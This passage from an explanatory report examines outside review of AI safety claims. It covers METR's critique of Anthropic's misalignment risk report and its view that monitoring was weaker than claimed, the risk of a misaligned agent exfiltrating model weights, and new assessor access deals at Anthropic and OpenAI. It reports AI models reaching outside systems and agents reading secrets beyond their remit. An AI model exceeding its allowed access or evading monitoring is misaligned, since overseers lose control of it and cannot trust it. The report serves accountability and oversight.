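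In October 2026 METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

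METR was reviewing the risk from misaligned models, so its conclusion doesn't establish whether model weights are secure. The finding about monitoring still matters for the transfer step, because monitoring may be the first control to detect an agent looking for weights. A safety case that relies on a model's limited capabilities also has to be redone for each stronger model.

Anthropic's reports support some of this caution. Anthropic admitted in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview that it had made errors in its security processes, as well as in training, monitoring and evaluation. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability but would be unacceptable for more capable models.

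Both companies gave outsiders deeper access late in the year. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

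This is better than reading a report for which the company chose the evidence. But these organisations mainly study how AI models behave and what happens inside them. Testing whether a weights file can leave a data centre requires specialists in networks, hardware and physical security, and neither announcement describes such testing as the assessors' main task.

The formal rules on outside review also leave gaps. Anthropic's policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusion. Reviewers then see nearly everything, and their comments cover whether the redactions were justified. An independent trust that helps govern the company can ask for a review at other times. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether those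 procedures worked.

### What outsiders still can't see

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a control's weaknesses would help an attacker. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version were misleading. But employees have a stake in the company, and most aren't security specialists.

Several of the factors that decided the hypothetical assessment are still not public, such as the speed of Anthropic's egress limits and the caveats on its controls. OpenAI lists penetration tests and audits in its framework without giving results, and it hasn't said whether the secrets its agents read in July could have exposed its weights.

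In August 2026, after Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems, a group of members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar sent the company a list of questions. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered them. The open questions included which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach.
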